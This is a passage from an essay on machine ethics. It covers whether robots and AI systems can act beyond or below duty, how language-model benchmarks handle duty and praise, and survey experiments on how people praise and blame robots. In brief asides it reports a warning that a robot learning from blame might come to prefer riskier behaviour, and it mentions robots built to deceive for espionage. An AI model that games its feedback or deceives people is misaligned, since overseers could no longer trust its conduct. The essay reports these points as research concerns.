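A robot with a good set of labels can still make mistakes when its options change. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an act can become supererogatory because of an option that nobody foresaw. Their example is a self-driving car in a one-way tunnel. It can go straight and kill three pedestrians, or swerve sharply into the wall and probably kill its passenger. Suppose people who see this case in a simulation judge that the car should swerve.

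On the road, however, the tunnel turns out to be wide enough for the car to slide along the wall. This might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil argue that the sharp swerve is still the best option by utilitarian standards, but is now supererogatory. The car no longer has to sacrifice its passenger to save the pedestrians, since it has a morally acceptable alternative.

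The details of the example don't quite support this. A probable death seems worse than the risk of two injuries, so the sharp swerve may not be the best option. The argument works better if sliding along the wall would do slightly more harm overall but spare the passenger. Also, the passenger, not the car, would make the sacrifice, so calling the car's swerve supererogatory is questionable.

The general point is still right, though, and the lift example shows it more simply. Suppose a nurse needs her load taken upstairs immediately to save a patient's life. If only the robot can take it, carrying the load may well be a duty. If a free porter then arrives, the robot may leave the load to the porter, and carrying it becomes a favour. A robot that had stored "carry urgent loads" as an obligation would now be wrong about its duties, although neither the load nor the patient has changed. To avoid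 this error, it would have to reassess whether carrying the load is a duty whenever its options changed.

Szabo and Modgil's framework scores each act by several moral theories and weights each theory by a "credence", roughly the share of people who support it. They suggest that when an act becomes supererogatory, the theory that recommends it should get less credence for that act. This makes the agent less likely to choose the act, but the framework has no separate status for supererogatory acts, so it doesn't record that the act is good and optional.

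It can also have strange results. Suppose the car gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and to a theory of duties, and both prefer the sharp swerve:

| Act | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Average with equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp swerve | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Slide along the wall | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The sharp swerve has the highest average at first. Now suppose the car cuts its credence in the utilitarian theory to a tenth of its previous value, but only for the sharp swerve. The two credences for each act must add up to 1, so for the sharp swerve they become about 0.09 for the utilitarian theory and 0.91 for the other, and the swerve's average falls to about 6.4. The car then slides along the wall, although both theories rank the sharp swerve higher.

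Szabo and Modgil prove that many ways of combining theories can have this kind of result. They don't think this is necessarily a flaw, because context can be a good reason to trust a theory less. That is plausible when a robot lacks the time or information to predict an act's consequences, but less plausible for supererogation. The mailwoman's rescue was optional, but that doesn't make it less good, so it is no reason to trust a theory less when it implies that she deserves praise.

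### Do language models separate the required from the admirable?

A language model can explain what "supererogatory" means, but that doesn't show it can consistently apply the distinction that these robots lack, and most tests don't check whether it can. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios.

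*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) scored models' responses to users' stated intentions by whether each response praised or criticised the user. For example, a model that told a user it was unethical to harm animals got a score of −1. The scores correlated fairly well with human ratings, from 0.61 for Llama-3 70B to 0.85 for Mixtral-8x22b. However, the scores don't show whether the models classed the actions they praised as obligatory. The models are also now more than two years old.

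*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) instead tested whether models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, judge something obligatory because of how a sentence is worded. When the researchers replaced "must" and "have to" with weaker expressions like "recommend" and "encourage", the models were much less likely to find an obligation. This shows that they can tell a demand from a suggestion. However, their judgements also changed in situations that clearly involved a duty, which suggests that they relied too much on the wording. A robot with this bias might decide it has to carry a load because the nurse said "you must help me", or that delivering the medicine is optional because the ward sister only "encouraged" it to be on time.

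Some studies ask models questions that don't separate what is required from what is good. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate actions from −10 ("very morally wrong") to 10 ("very morally virtuous"). *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) used a scale from −2 to +2 for its 229 acts. Its instructions give returning a lost wallet with the cash inside as an example of +1, and suffering severe burns to save a stranger from a burning building as an example of +2. Most people would say that you have to return the wallet but don't have to go into the building. On this scale, the two acts differ only in how good they are. A model could rate every act correctly and still be unable to identify which ones it would be wrong to leave undone. To test this, researchers would have to ask separately whether the person had to do each act and what she deserves for doing it or leaving it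 undone.

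## Whether a machine can go beyond its duty

A robot could label every act correctly and still never do anything supererogatory itself. The table for the lift doesn't settle whether a robot can go beyond its duty, because the last column records what a human porter would deserve. When the robot carries the nurse's load and loses its charging slot, it may not have gone beyond any duty of its own, and the nurse may have no one to thank.

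### One scale for robots and people

Selmer Bringsjord, who led the 2006 paper on codes for hospital robots, later argued for many more categories. His 2017 ethical hierarchy puts humans and robots on a single scale from the diabolical to the morally perfect, with levels of suberogation towards the bottom and levels of supererogation towards the top. He asked whether robots can be more moral than humans, and concluded that making them obey the law is sensible for now but not enough. He also concluded that the vast majority of deontic logics are morally inexpressive, whether they describe robots or people. This is a fair criticism of SDL, but less so of DWE, which can at least rank the permitted options.

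*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the hierarchy, treating legal obligations as the weakest moral obligations, just before ethical obligations on the same scale. In the paper's simulations, an AI locks a gunman's weapon unless it can prove that the doctrine of double effect allows the shot. This doctrine permits some acts with bad side effects, for example if the agent intends only the good effects and doesn't use the bad ones as a means. The act also must not be forbidden, and the paper tightens this condition by requiring it to be neutral or better in the hierarchy. This rules out suberogatory acts. A delivery robot using the same test could never justify pushing ahead at the lift, even in a hospital that permits it, because the act is worse than neutral.

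Bringsjord's hierarchy allows a robot to go beyond its duty, but not as far as a person can. He places an imaginary robot's rescue on the first level of supererogation and says the same rescue by a human would clearly belong on the second. He bases this difference on consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and controlling action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to have an experience. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, include Bringsjord's view that persons must have phenomenal consciousness and that robots can't be persons. They also acknowledge that a formal model of temptation captures only the mechanical part and misses the surge of emotion people feel when they give in or resist.

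If the robot feels no fear or pain, it makes sense to rank its rescue below the human one, but it is harder to see why the rescue should still count as supererogatory. People may decline to enter a burning building largely because of the harm they could suffer. A rescuer who faces no such harm seems to deserve less praise, but she also seems to lose her excuse for staying outside. Bringsjord's ranking reflects only the reduced praise.

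### The best action without a hero

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, think that roboticists should ask what the best action is rather than how virtuous the robot is. In one of their cases, a robot is repairing a road with a jackhammer when a child runs after a ball into the path of a car that can't stop in time. People would call a human repair worker a hero for risking her life to save the child. If she threw herself in front of the car, they might also regret it, because her family and friends were counting on her. The robot may have no relationships and no personal stake in surviving, so any physical means of saving the child could be correct for it, even removing one of its limbs to use as a tool.

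In another case, a robot is helping its user with the shopping when someone falls onto the subway track two minutes before a train is due. The robot climbs down and gets the person out, then braces for the braking train to hit it and push it along the track. Scheutz and Arnold ask whether a robot that does such things could be going "above and beyond", since it has none of the conflicting desires and affections that make the same act hard for a person. They don't quite answer, but they allow that there may be reasons to keep treating such acts as exceptional, such as discouraging excessive deference to robots. They consider this secondary to getting the best action.

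They propose storing norms as contexts that make an act or a state of affairs obligatory or permitted, or not obligatory or not permitted. The familiar gap in this scheme matters even if robots have no supererogatory acts of their own to represent, because a robot also has to judge people. If the subway robot applied its own norm to everyone, it would conclude that every passenger on the platform had a duty to jump. Scheutz and Arnold worry that people might copy the robot, and suggest that it may have to prevent this as well as carry out the rescue. To do that, it needs to represent the jump as its own job and as something nobody else has to do.

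Scheutz and Arnold find Bringsjord's hierarchy helpful for separating human heroism from the norms a robot should use. But they object that it relies too heavily on deontic categories to adapt to cases like these, and they prefer a mixture of fixed principles and learning.

Pengelly (2023), in *The possibilities of machine morality*, explains more fully why the human concept might not apply to machines. Human limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another and how far they can pursue moral ideals. Machines don't share those limits, so Pengelly argues that machine supererogation, if it is possible at all, would need a very different justification. For example, Szabo and Modgil say that jumping into a stormy sea to save someone goes beyond what is reasonably expected from anyone. But people would expect a waterproof rescue robot to do it.

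Pengelly has also criticised machine ethics for a bias towards duty. He thinks the field's narrow focus on social morality oversimplifies moral theory, neglects promising research, and weakens the case that machines could be moral subjects and not just tools. This criticism is compatible with his doubt that machines can perform acts beyond duty. He argues that supererogation is clearly part of morality but doesn't easily fit machines, so researchers can't assume that human moral concepts will apply to machines without substantial changes.

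### Freedom to leave the act undone

An act is supererogatory only if the agent is free to omit it. Being free could mean that no norm requires the act, or that the agent is able to do something else. A hospital can easily make the robot free in the first sense by not requiring it to carry loads.

The robot's ability to do otherwise is more controversial. An essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that morality requires a choice between alternatives, so an AI with hardwired ethical standards is a "moral exemplar" and not a moral agent. But The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites Malle and Scheutz's view that a robot shows choice and intentional action if it can gather information and use it to guide its actions towards its goals. The delivery robot would probably pass that test, since it compares several deliveries before picking one.

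Predictability alone shouldn't disqualify a robot's act from going beyond duty. A kind porter might carry every load she sees without having a duty to. Who made the choice seems more important. If a designer gave the robot a rule to carry every load, the designer made the choice and the robot carried it out. The robot has a better claim to have chosen if it weighed a nurse's needs against its battery level and could have decided either way, although a designer still shaped how it weighs them.

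### Cost and motive

Many philosophers expect a supererogatory act to involve sacrifice. In the lift example, the robot loses its charging slot, but it isn't clear that this is a sacrifice *for the robot*. Robohub published a blunt version of this doubt in a discussion of war, on the grounds that robots "have no lives to lose" and no personal plans to sacrifice. The nurse's relief is just as valuable either way, but the robot may not have been generous at all.

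What a person risks or gives up in a rescue helps explain why it is both admirable and optional. *Must We Be Perfect?* observes that heroic acts seem supererogatory because they are too demanding to expect of anyone, and calls this intuitive support "surprisingly fragile". For a robot that can't suffer or lose anything, the support seems to disappear.

As for motive, Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, asks whether it matters how a robot reaches its decision. It matters a great deal in McNamara's cases of the plotter and the Pharisee, who both do more good than they have to but deserve no praise. Similarly, one robot might carry the load because its planner gives weight to the nurse's relief, and another because anyone with a load gets priority at the lift. An engineer could tell them apart by setting the value of the nurse's relief to zero. The first robot would then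 leave the load on the floor, while the second would still carry it.

Whether this difference amounts to a good motive depends on which concept of moral agency one accepts. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) contrasts a "standard" concept with a functionalist one. On the standard concept, artificial agents lack the necessary internal mental states, so nothing they do can give them moral qualities, however human it looks. A functionalist could accept the engineer's test as evidence that one robot helped for the right reason, but someone who holds the standard view would reply that neither robot had a reason of its own.

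### A rescuer with nothing to lose

The doubt about sacrifice leads to a more precise argument that a machine can't exceed its duty. In Knoks and Streit's example Save One or Two, you would lose your legs if you saved both Alice and Bob, and a purely justifying reason to keep your legs permits you to save just one person.

A robot with no interests, if put in your place, would still lose its legs, but this would not be a reason for it to hold back. The only reasons left are the two requiring reasons, to save Alice and to save Bob. Whichever comes first, the other is compatible with it, so the only possible set is the one in which the robot saves both. Saving both is therefore required. The logic even implies that the robot must lose its legs, since that follows from saving both.

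The result holds beyond this example. In Knoks and Streit's definitions, the only difference between what an agent ought to do and what it must do comes from purely justifying reasons. If there are none, a robot must do whatever it ought to do. It may still have a choice, such as when it can reach only one of Alice and Bob and may choose either, but no option can be better than duty requires. Knoks and Streit don't draw this conclusion about machines, but it follows directly from their definitions.

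It also doesn't depend entirely on their system. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, likewise hold that supererogation arises when justifying reasons conflict with requiring reasons. If they are right, an agent with no justifying reasons of its own has nothing to weigh against the reasons to help.

In the lift example, if neither the charging slot nor the time saved counts as a reason for the robot, only the helpful delivery is permitted. A robot that waits its turn and brings the medicine on time, but leaves the nurse's load behind, then fails in its duty. Pushing ahead is also forbidden, so the robot has no supererogatory or suberogatory option left.

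Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, reached a related conclusion while discussing utilitarianism, the theory that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness. Bernard Williams and Susan Wolf argued that such a demanding morality would make people abandon the projects and attachments that give them a life of their own. Grau thinks this objection is powerful for humans but has little force for a robot with no such projects. James Gips had already suggested that robots could become moral saints more easily than people.

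Grau adds that a robot would still wrong a patient by harvesting their organs to save five others, however its makers had designed it. People may refuse to make sacrifices because they have interests of their own, so a robot without interests might have to give up its own legs. But it would have no more right than a surgeon to take someone else's, because other people have rights against being sacrificed.

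The argument also assumes that the robot can have duties. A critic could say that a machine without interests or consciousness has functions but no duties, and that the duty belongs to the people who build and run it. Those people would then have to make the robot save both Alice and Bob if they could. This changes who is at fault when the robot saves only one, but the robot still couldn't go beyond its duty, because it would have none.

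Whether any AI systems have interests is still disputed in 2026. If some do, a rescue could harm those interests, which would again give the systems a justifying reason to hold back. Designers might try to remove the conflict by making such a system eager to be sacrificed. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness* (2018) warns against this for AI that deserves the same moral consideration as humans, which should instead have self-respect and the freedom to explore other values. Grau would avoid giving moral robots a self with its own projects, since it may be wrong to create such a robot and then make it subordinate those projects to everyone else's good. The two proposals are compatible, because Schwitzgebel's is about how to treat a machine with such a self if one is built.

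### Other people's reasons to protect the robot

A robot's legs can matter to other people even if they don't matter to the robot. Somebody paid for them, the robot needs them for its work, and other patients may depend on that work. An opponent of the argument from interests could therefore say that there is still a reason to protect the robot's body, but that it now belongs to someone else.

This reply partly works, but its success depends largely on what kind of reason returns. The table shows four versions of Save One or Two, analyzed using Knoks and Streit's definitions.

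| Reason to keep the legs | Status of the reason | What the rescuer must do | What the rescuer ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rescuer's own interest | purely justifying | save at least one | save both |
| None | absent | save both | save both |
| The owner's property | purely justifying, but outweighed by each life | save both | save both |
| Other patients' need for the robot | requiring, and not outweighed | save at least one | save at least one |

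Only the rescuer's own interest produces a gap between "must" and "ought", and so leaves room for supererogation.

An owner doesn't have to spend everything he has on helping strangers, so his interest in the robot could be a purely justifying reason, as a person's interest in her own legs is. But robot legs are only equipment, and most people would think that a life outweighs them. In that case, the logic requires the robot to save both people. The stakes are more even at the lift. If neither the hospital's interest in a charged robot nor the nurse's relief outweighs the other, carrying the load is optional but still what the robot ought to do.

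Ownership can therefore make small favours optional for a robot while leaving rescues that involve great sacrifice required. This is a strange result, because for people the most heroic acts are usually the clearest examples of supererogation. Ownership also changes whose generosity is at issue, because the charging slot a robot gives away belongs to the hospital. The hospital therefore has to permit such favours before anyone can call them generous.

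The assigned task produces a different kind of reason, one that requires action. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) describes a robot for elderly people that has to keep weighing several considerations, including reminding patients about medication, offering to do tasks for them, and staying charged enough to perform its duties. A robot that runs down its battery doing favours may fail to deliver someone's medicine. The patient's need for medicine is a requiring reason, so if it outweighs the favour, the robot must not do the favour.

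The needs of future patients work in the same way, because a robot that loses its legs can't rescue anyone later. As the last row of the table shows, if these needs are as strong a reason as the others, the robot may save one person and keep its legs, or save both. But saving both is no longer what it ought to do, since it would meet some people's needs at the expense of others', so neither option exceeds its duty.

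The weight of these future needs also depends on the supply of robots. Scheutz and Arnold suggest that a companion robot might count permanent damage to its hardware only as the loss of whatever good a quick replacement couldn't do. We wouldn't judge a human rescuer's injuries this way. If the hospital has a spare robot, there may be almost nothing to weigh against the second rescue, but if the damaged robot is the only one for a hundred miles, its battery and limbs are worth protecting.

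A human rescuer can have all these reasons too, because she may have an employer and people who depend on her. The robot, however, has no reason to hold back that it could set aside simply because the loss would be its own. The argument from interests therefore still holds, despite this reply, for rescues that demand a serious sacrifice. Small favours can still be optional and better than duty requires, but only if the robot's norms include the owner's prerogatives.

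### Who earns the praise

Suppose the repair robot saves the child and the car destroys it. The result is excellent, and people will want to praise someone.

The designer gave the robot the ability to rescue the child, perhaps years earlier. If building a safe robot was her job, she met a duty, although she may deserve praise for doing it well. If she risked her career by insisting on the rescue feature when her employer wanted to drop it, she may have done something supererogatory herself. But that was a different act from the rescue, and it would have been just as brave if no child had ever run into the road.

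The owner pays for the loss. He was generous if he agreed in advance to let the robot destroy itself to save strangers when he had no duty to do so, but not if he never thought about it. An operator who sent the robot into the road by remote control made the decision that mattered, but she was safe, and with a child's life at stake she probably had a duty to do it.

Quite possibly, then, nobody did anything supererogatory. In the human case, one person notices the danger, decides to act and bears the loss. With a robot, the machine can notice the danger, the designer can decide how it responds and the owner can bear the loss, so none of them meets all the conditions. Scheutz and Arnold's title, "Feats without Heroes", describes this outcome.

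People may also deserve no praise for good results that they didn't foresee. If a learning robot starts carrying loads for nurses and its designers never considered that it might, the designers are in roughly the position of the Pharisee who handed over an extra pound of wheat by mistake. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for harm that such a system directly causes. Whether anyone is responsible is just as important a question when the system does something good.

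### Is a rude robot just badly designed?

A patient can resent a porter who pushes past, but would naturally report a fault if a robot did the same. This is often right, because a designer who programmed the robot to minimise travel time may never have considered people waiting at the lift. The robot's conduct is then evidence of careless design, and the sensible remedy is to change the planner.

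But the word "fault" doesn't fit every case. A hospital might know that its robots push ahead and keep them that way to save a few minutes per delivery. Nothing has malfunctioned, and by assumption no rule forbids it. The hospital's choice to treat its patients inconsiderately is a good example of suberogation. The same could be true of an operator who marks every delivery as urgent to end her shift sooner.

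Some designers may want a robot to behave badly. Bringsjord expects robots capable of suberogatory acts to be useful in espionage. He has much worse conduct in mind than rudeness at a lift, but designers could intend either. A robot that deceives someone because its makers built it to deceive is working as designed, so it is misleading to call the deception a design fault.

It is therefore usually better to treat a robot's suberogatory conduct as a sign of something people did, such as making a mistake, setting a shabby policy or misusing the controls. The robot still needs to represent its act as permitted but bad. A maintenance log that recorded only violations would omit the patient the robot pushed past, so nobody would know there was anything to fix.

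### Deserved praise and useful praise

Someone deserves praise because of what she did and why she did it, but praise is useful if it has good effects. For example, parents often praise a small child for not hitting his sister, though this is the minimum expected of him, because they hope he will keep it up.

Most doubts about praising machines concern what robots deserve. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that only humans currently count as full ethical agents, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentionality. The category comes from the philosopher James Moor, who argues in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that robot ethics can make progress without settling whether robots could ever be full ethical agents. Pengelly thinks people don't yet understand machine agency well enough to judge whether a machine is culpable, or to blame it effectively.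 He suggests a conception of responsibility, for both humans and machines, that puts understanding before blame.

Praise and blame can be useful whether or not a robot deserves them, and their usefulness is much easier to establish. If the delivery robot learns from feedback, a nurse who presses a "thank you" button after it carries her load may make it more likely to help again. Blame could work too. The Gradient's essay argues that robots can't cope with human social situations by following fixed rules, and people have a practical reason to criticise a robot that can learn from criticism.

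Cross (2015), in *Can morality be computed?*, connects the two ideas through people's feelings. On her view, if we can feel gratitude or resentment towards a machine, we see it as a responsible agent. This may be true of how we see it, but people also swear at printers. A nurse's gratitude can explain why she thanks the robot without showing that the thanks are deserved. (How people in fact respond to robots is a matter for experiments.)

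A designer who stores McNamara's praise scores in a robot has to store them separately from its training signals. The scores should reflect what people would deserve for each act. Praising the robot for delivering on time may be useful during training, even though delivering on time is its duty. If the robot treated every act that earns useful praise as praiseworthy, it could wrongly conclude that porters who deliver on time deserve special credit.

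Praising or blaming a robot can also have bad effects. Thanking the robot may distract people from the hospital that gave up charging time to let it help, and blaming it may let the hospital escape criticism for a rude policy. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* expresses the hope that robots which behave more ethically than most humans could be good role models. This idea is plausible for waiting at the lift, where anyone can do what the robot does, but dangerous on the subway platform, where a passenger who follows the robot's example may be killed.

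## How people praise and blame robots

The people around a delivery robot may thank it, resent it, and draw conclusions from what it praises in others. Psychologists can measure these reactions, though asking the public can't settle whether a robot deserves thanks. The evidence on human agents comes first because psychologists know more about how people judge each other.

### Praise for duties and for acts beyond duty

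*Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports six studies of the link between praise and duty. In the first, 150 Americans each named one act they considered a duty and one they considered above and beyond duty, then rated both on four scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Duty | Beyond duty | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely they would be to do it | 6.52 | 5.11 | 0.73 |
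| Whether people should do it | 6.35 | 5.26 | 0.68 |
| Praise deserved for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 | 0.76 |
| Blame deserved for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 | 0.60 |

(Here d is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

The ratings only roughly fit the standard analysis of supererogation. Participants assigned a fair amount of praise for doing duties and some blame for omitting acts beyond duty, although by definition nobody is blameworthy for omitting a supererogatory act. Perhaps some had in mind acts that Mellema would call quasi-supererogatory, such as returning a favour at some inconvenience. They also thought that people *should* do acts beyond duty, which makes sense if "should" is weaker than "must", as McNamara holds "ought" to be. The instructions explained the difference between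 duties and acts beyond duty, so the study doesn't show that people would draw it unprompted.

For acts beyond duty, ratings of whether people should do the act correlated with blame for omitting it (0.40) but hardly with praise for doing it (0.15). This gives some support for storing the two scores separately. The beneficiaries participants named for duties were usually very close to them, like a parent (87%), while those they named for acts beyond duty were usually strangers or people in general (68%).

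### What people infer from praise

People expect someone who is praised for an act to repeat it. Anderson and colleagues asked 100 people whether someone who received praise in an unfamiliar situation would do the same thing again, and the average answer was 6.34, where 7 meant "definitely". But if people give more praise to acts beyond duty, someone who hears an act praised might instead conclude that nobody had to do it.

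The next study asked 1,146 people to imagine visiting a foreign country where they or someone else helped an elderly man with his bags. A bystander praised the help, merely acknowledged it, or made no comment. When someone else had helped and the bystander praised it, participants estimated that 51% of people in that country would help, compared with 62% when the bystander made no comment. Praise also made helping seem less required (3.27 against 3.74 on a seven-point scale). But the bystander's response explained only about 2% of the variation in these ratings.

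A study of tipping with 580 people found much larger effects. Participants imagined giving a taxi driver a 15% tip in a country whose customs they didn't know. Their host's wife then called the tip nice or rude, or just said she was glad they had arrived safely.

| Average answer | Praise | Neutral remark | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country who tip at least 15% | 26% | 51% | 46% |
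| How required people feel to tip (1–7) | 3.04 | 4.42 | 5.05 |
| How acceptable it would be to tip less next time (1–7) | 5.28 | 3.81 | 3.10 |
| Own next tip, from much less (1) to much more (7) | 3.48 | 3.95 | 4.77 |

The wife's remark explained between 14% and 20% of the variation in each of these answers. In a similar study of 300 people about a restaurant tip, praise again made tipping seem much less common, but the remark explained only 3% of the variation in what participants said they would tip next time.

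Praise seems to change people's beliefs about local norms more than their own moral views. In another study, 440 people read about a player who received $10 and gave $4 of it to a stranger. When an observer praised the gift, participants thought that recipients expected less ($3.58, against $4.33 after a neutral message). But praise hardly changed their view of how much players *should* give ($4.61 against $4.68) or their prediction of the player's next gift. The studies only measured judgements about imagined situations, so they don't show that praise makes people less generous in practice.

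### A robot that hands out praise

Only people gave praise in these studies, so applying the findings to robots that give praise takes some guesswork. Still, a new porter might well assume that the hospital's robot knows the hospital's rules. If it tells her "that was really kind of you" when she delivers medicine on time, she may conclude that punctual delivery is a courtesy rather than a duty. She would be right to draw that conclusion about carrying a nurse's load if the robot praised her for that instead. A robot that praises people therefore needs to know which acts are required as well as which are good.

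For duties, the robot could just confirm that the medicine has arrived, though even this may not be entirely neutral. Participants who imagined helping the elderly man themselves estimated that 49% of people in the country would help, whether the bystander praised them or only acknowledged their help. When the bystander said nothing, the estimate was 56%. Anderson and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference between helping and watching someone else help, and they advise against reading too much into it.

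Blame could mislead people about suberogatory acts. In the taxi study, criticism of the tip made tipping seem more required than a neutral remark did, although in the restaurant study it didn't increase how much people seemed to expect tips. If the robot scolds a visitor for pushing past a patient at the lift, bystanders may infer that the hospital forbids it. The robot could reduce both risks by saying outright whether the act is required, optional or forbidden, for example by thanking a porter for help that she didn't have to give.

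### Whether robots have different duties

Most experiments on judgements of robots use versions of the trolley problem. In 2015, Malle and colleagues ran two, with 316 people in total. A runaway train will crash and kill the four miners on board unless it is switched onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. The decision is up to a repairman in some versions and a repair robot in others. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed it more for not doing so. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), Zhang, Wu and colleagues interpret these results to mean that people may even consider robots *obligated* to make the sacrifice.

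If so, a robot would have a duty where a person has a choice. The argument that a machine without interests has fewer options leads to a similar conclusion, but it concerns what the robot itself gives up, whereas in the mine case someone else dies.

Later studies have mostly found similar norms for humans and robots in this kind of case. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave each of 1,002 American adults one of four versions of the mine story. The table shows how many thought it was permissible for the agent to divert the train, and how many thought the agent should. For the engineers, the questions were about programming the robot to divert it.

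| Agent judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The 5.6-point difference between the repairman and the robot in the last column isn't statistically significant (p = 0.143), but with about 250 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Chen and Xie also cite thirteen studies that Malle and colleagues published in 2025. These found that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in trolley-style dilemmas, but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing.

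Whether people apply different norms to humans and robots may depend on the type of dilemma. *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023) reports similar norms for both in the trolley case. In the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it, more people thought that a robot should act than thought a human should.

Mentioning the engineers had a clearer effect in Chen and Xie's experiment, where it reduced the share of people who thought the robot should divert the train by about ten percentage points (p = 0.008). They suggest that people may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to leaving such a decision to a machine. Patients might similarly forgive a robot for pushing ahead at the lift until they learn that the hospital programmed it to, but a scenario about killing a miner is not a safe basis for that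 conclusion.

Rescue dilemmas provide better evidence that people allow robots less freedom. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people in total, and removes the option of doing nothing. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing the two people who had caused it. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes the case as a rescue at sea after two drunk people cause an emergency, and reports that people judged human lifeguards no more harshly for one choice than for the other. The choice therefore looks optional for humans and much less so for robots. But judging one choice more favourably doesn't prove that people thought it was required.

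### Similar norms but different blame

In three studies of a national security dilemma, Malle, Magar and Scheutz found that people applied the same norms to a human and a robot but assigned them different amounts of blame. They favor the explanation that people accept different justifications from the two kinds of agent. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared judgments of a robot pilot and a human pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants rated the action about equally wrong in both cases, but the kind of pilot had a large effect on how much moral responsibility they assigned. This difference between judgments of wrongness and responsibility resembles the distinction between an act's deontic status and what the act reflects about the agent.

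The direction of the difference in blame is less consistent. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), a follow-up to the 2015 experiments by Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues, added drawings of a human, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a stationary AI to the mine story. Participants used a slider to rate how much blame the agent deserved. In the first experiment, with 633 people and neutral wording, the human got more blame for switching the train (47.9) than for not switching it (27.8), while the mechanical robot got more for not switching it (31.4) than for switching it (24.0). The humanoid robot, like the human, got more blame for switching it.

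There is only limited evidence that people treat a robot like a person if it looks like one. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment, with 941 people, did not replicate the difference between the human and the mechanical robot, and people blamed both more for acting. In a third, with 423 people, the pattern returned but was weak (p = 0.08 when participants saw pictures). Malle and Scheutz acknowledge that the effect is fairly small.

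Wording also mattered, since the difference in the first experiment disappeared when the story described the act as directing the train "toward the single miner". Chen and Xie describe the act in much the same way, which might have helped hide a difference between their repairman and their robot, though they didn't measure blame.

Across the three experiments, between 23% and 36% of participants explicitly rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent, about twice as many as rejected calling its act morally wrong. They often did so by setting the slider to zero, so a zero can mean either that the participant thought the robot did nothing blameworthy or that they thought robots cannot be blamed at all. A designer who used praise and blame scores from a survey would have to separate these answers.

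Zhang and colleagues found yet another pattern when they asked 195 students to judge either a railway worker or an AI program in a trolley case. On a 100-point scale, the AI got more blame than the worker (44.0 against 31.6) whether or not it diverted the trolley, although participants considered its behaviour as permissible as the worker's. In the footbridge case, 194 other students judged the AI and the human similarly, but judged pushing the person much more harshly than doing nothing. The students may not be representative, and a computer program isn't the same as a robot standing beside the track. Culture doesn't obviously explain why the studies disagree, since Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report parallel patterns of blame for robots in the United States and Japan in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*.

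### What the robot knew

The lift example is closer to an experiment in which nobody has to choose who dies. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 people read about "Jarvis", who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions, dry weather made the pollution severe and many people fell ill. In others, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

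Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution explained about 22% of the variation in blame, compared with about 4% for whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say it of the person or the company. If these results carry over to small discourtesies, people will judge a robot that pushes past a patient it has detected much more harshly than one that failed to detect him.

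The one exception was that participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill. They also blamed the robot less in this case than when rain had prevented any harm, though this difference was only just significant even when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047). Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that a robot learning from blame might come to prefer riskier behaviour, because it would be blamed less when things went badly. At the lift, for example, a patient whom the robot knocked over might complain about the hospital, while one it narrowly missed might press the robot's "bad behaviour" button.

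### Praise for robots

Researchers have studied praise for robots much less than blame. In an early experiment, people played a cooperative game with partners shown on a screen. Participants praised and punished computers, humans and very machine-like robots similarly, but they praised robots that looked strongly human or animal more and punished them less. A follow-up used Aibo, a robot dog that made mistakes in 20% or 40% of cases. Participants praised it more than a human partner and punished it just as much. These results are mostly of historical interest, because few participants in the first experiment believed they were really playing with a robot, and the praise was for playing a game, not for doing good.

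In more recent work, the balance between praise and blame changed with the wording of the stories and the question about responsibility. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with short stories in which a human's or a robot's action has good or bad consequences. When the stories described the agent's mental states, participants held both the human and the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, participants gave both agents more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones, and considered the good consequences more intentional.

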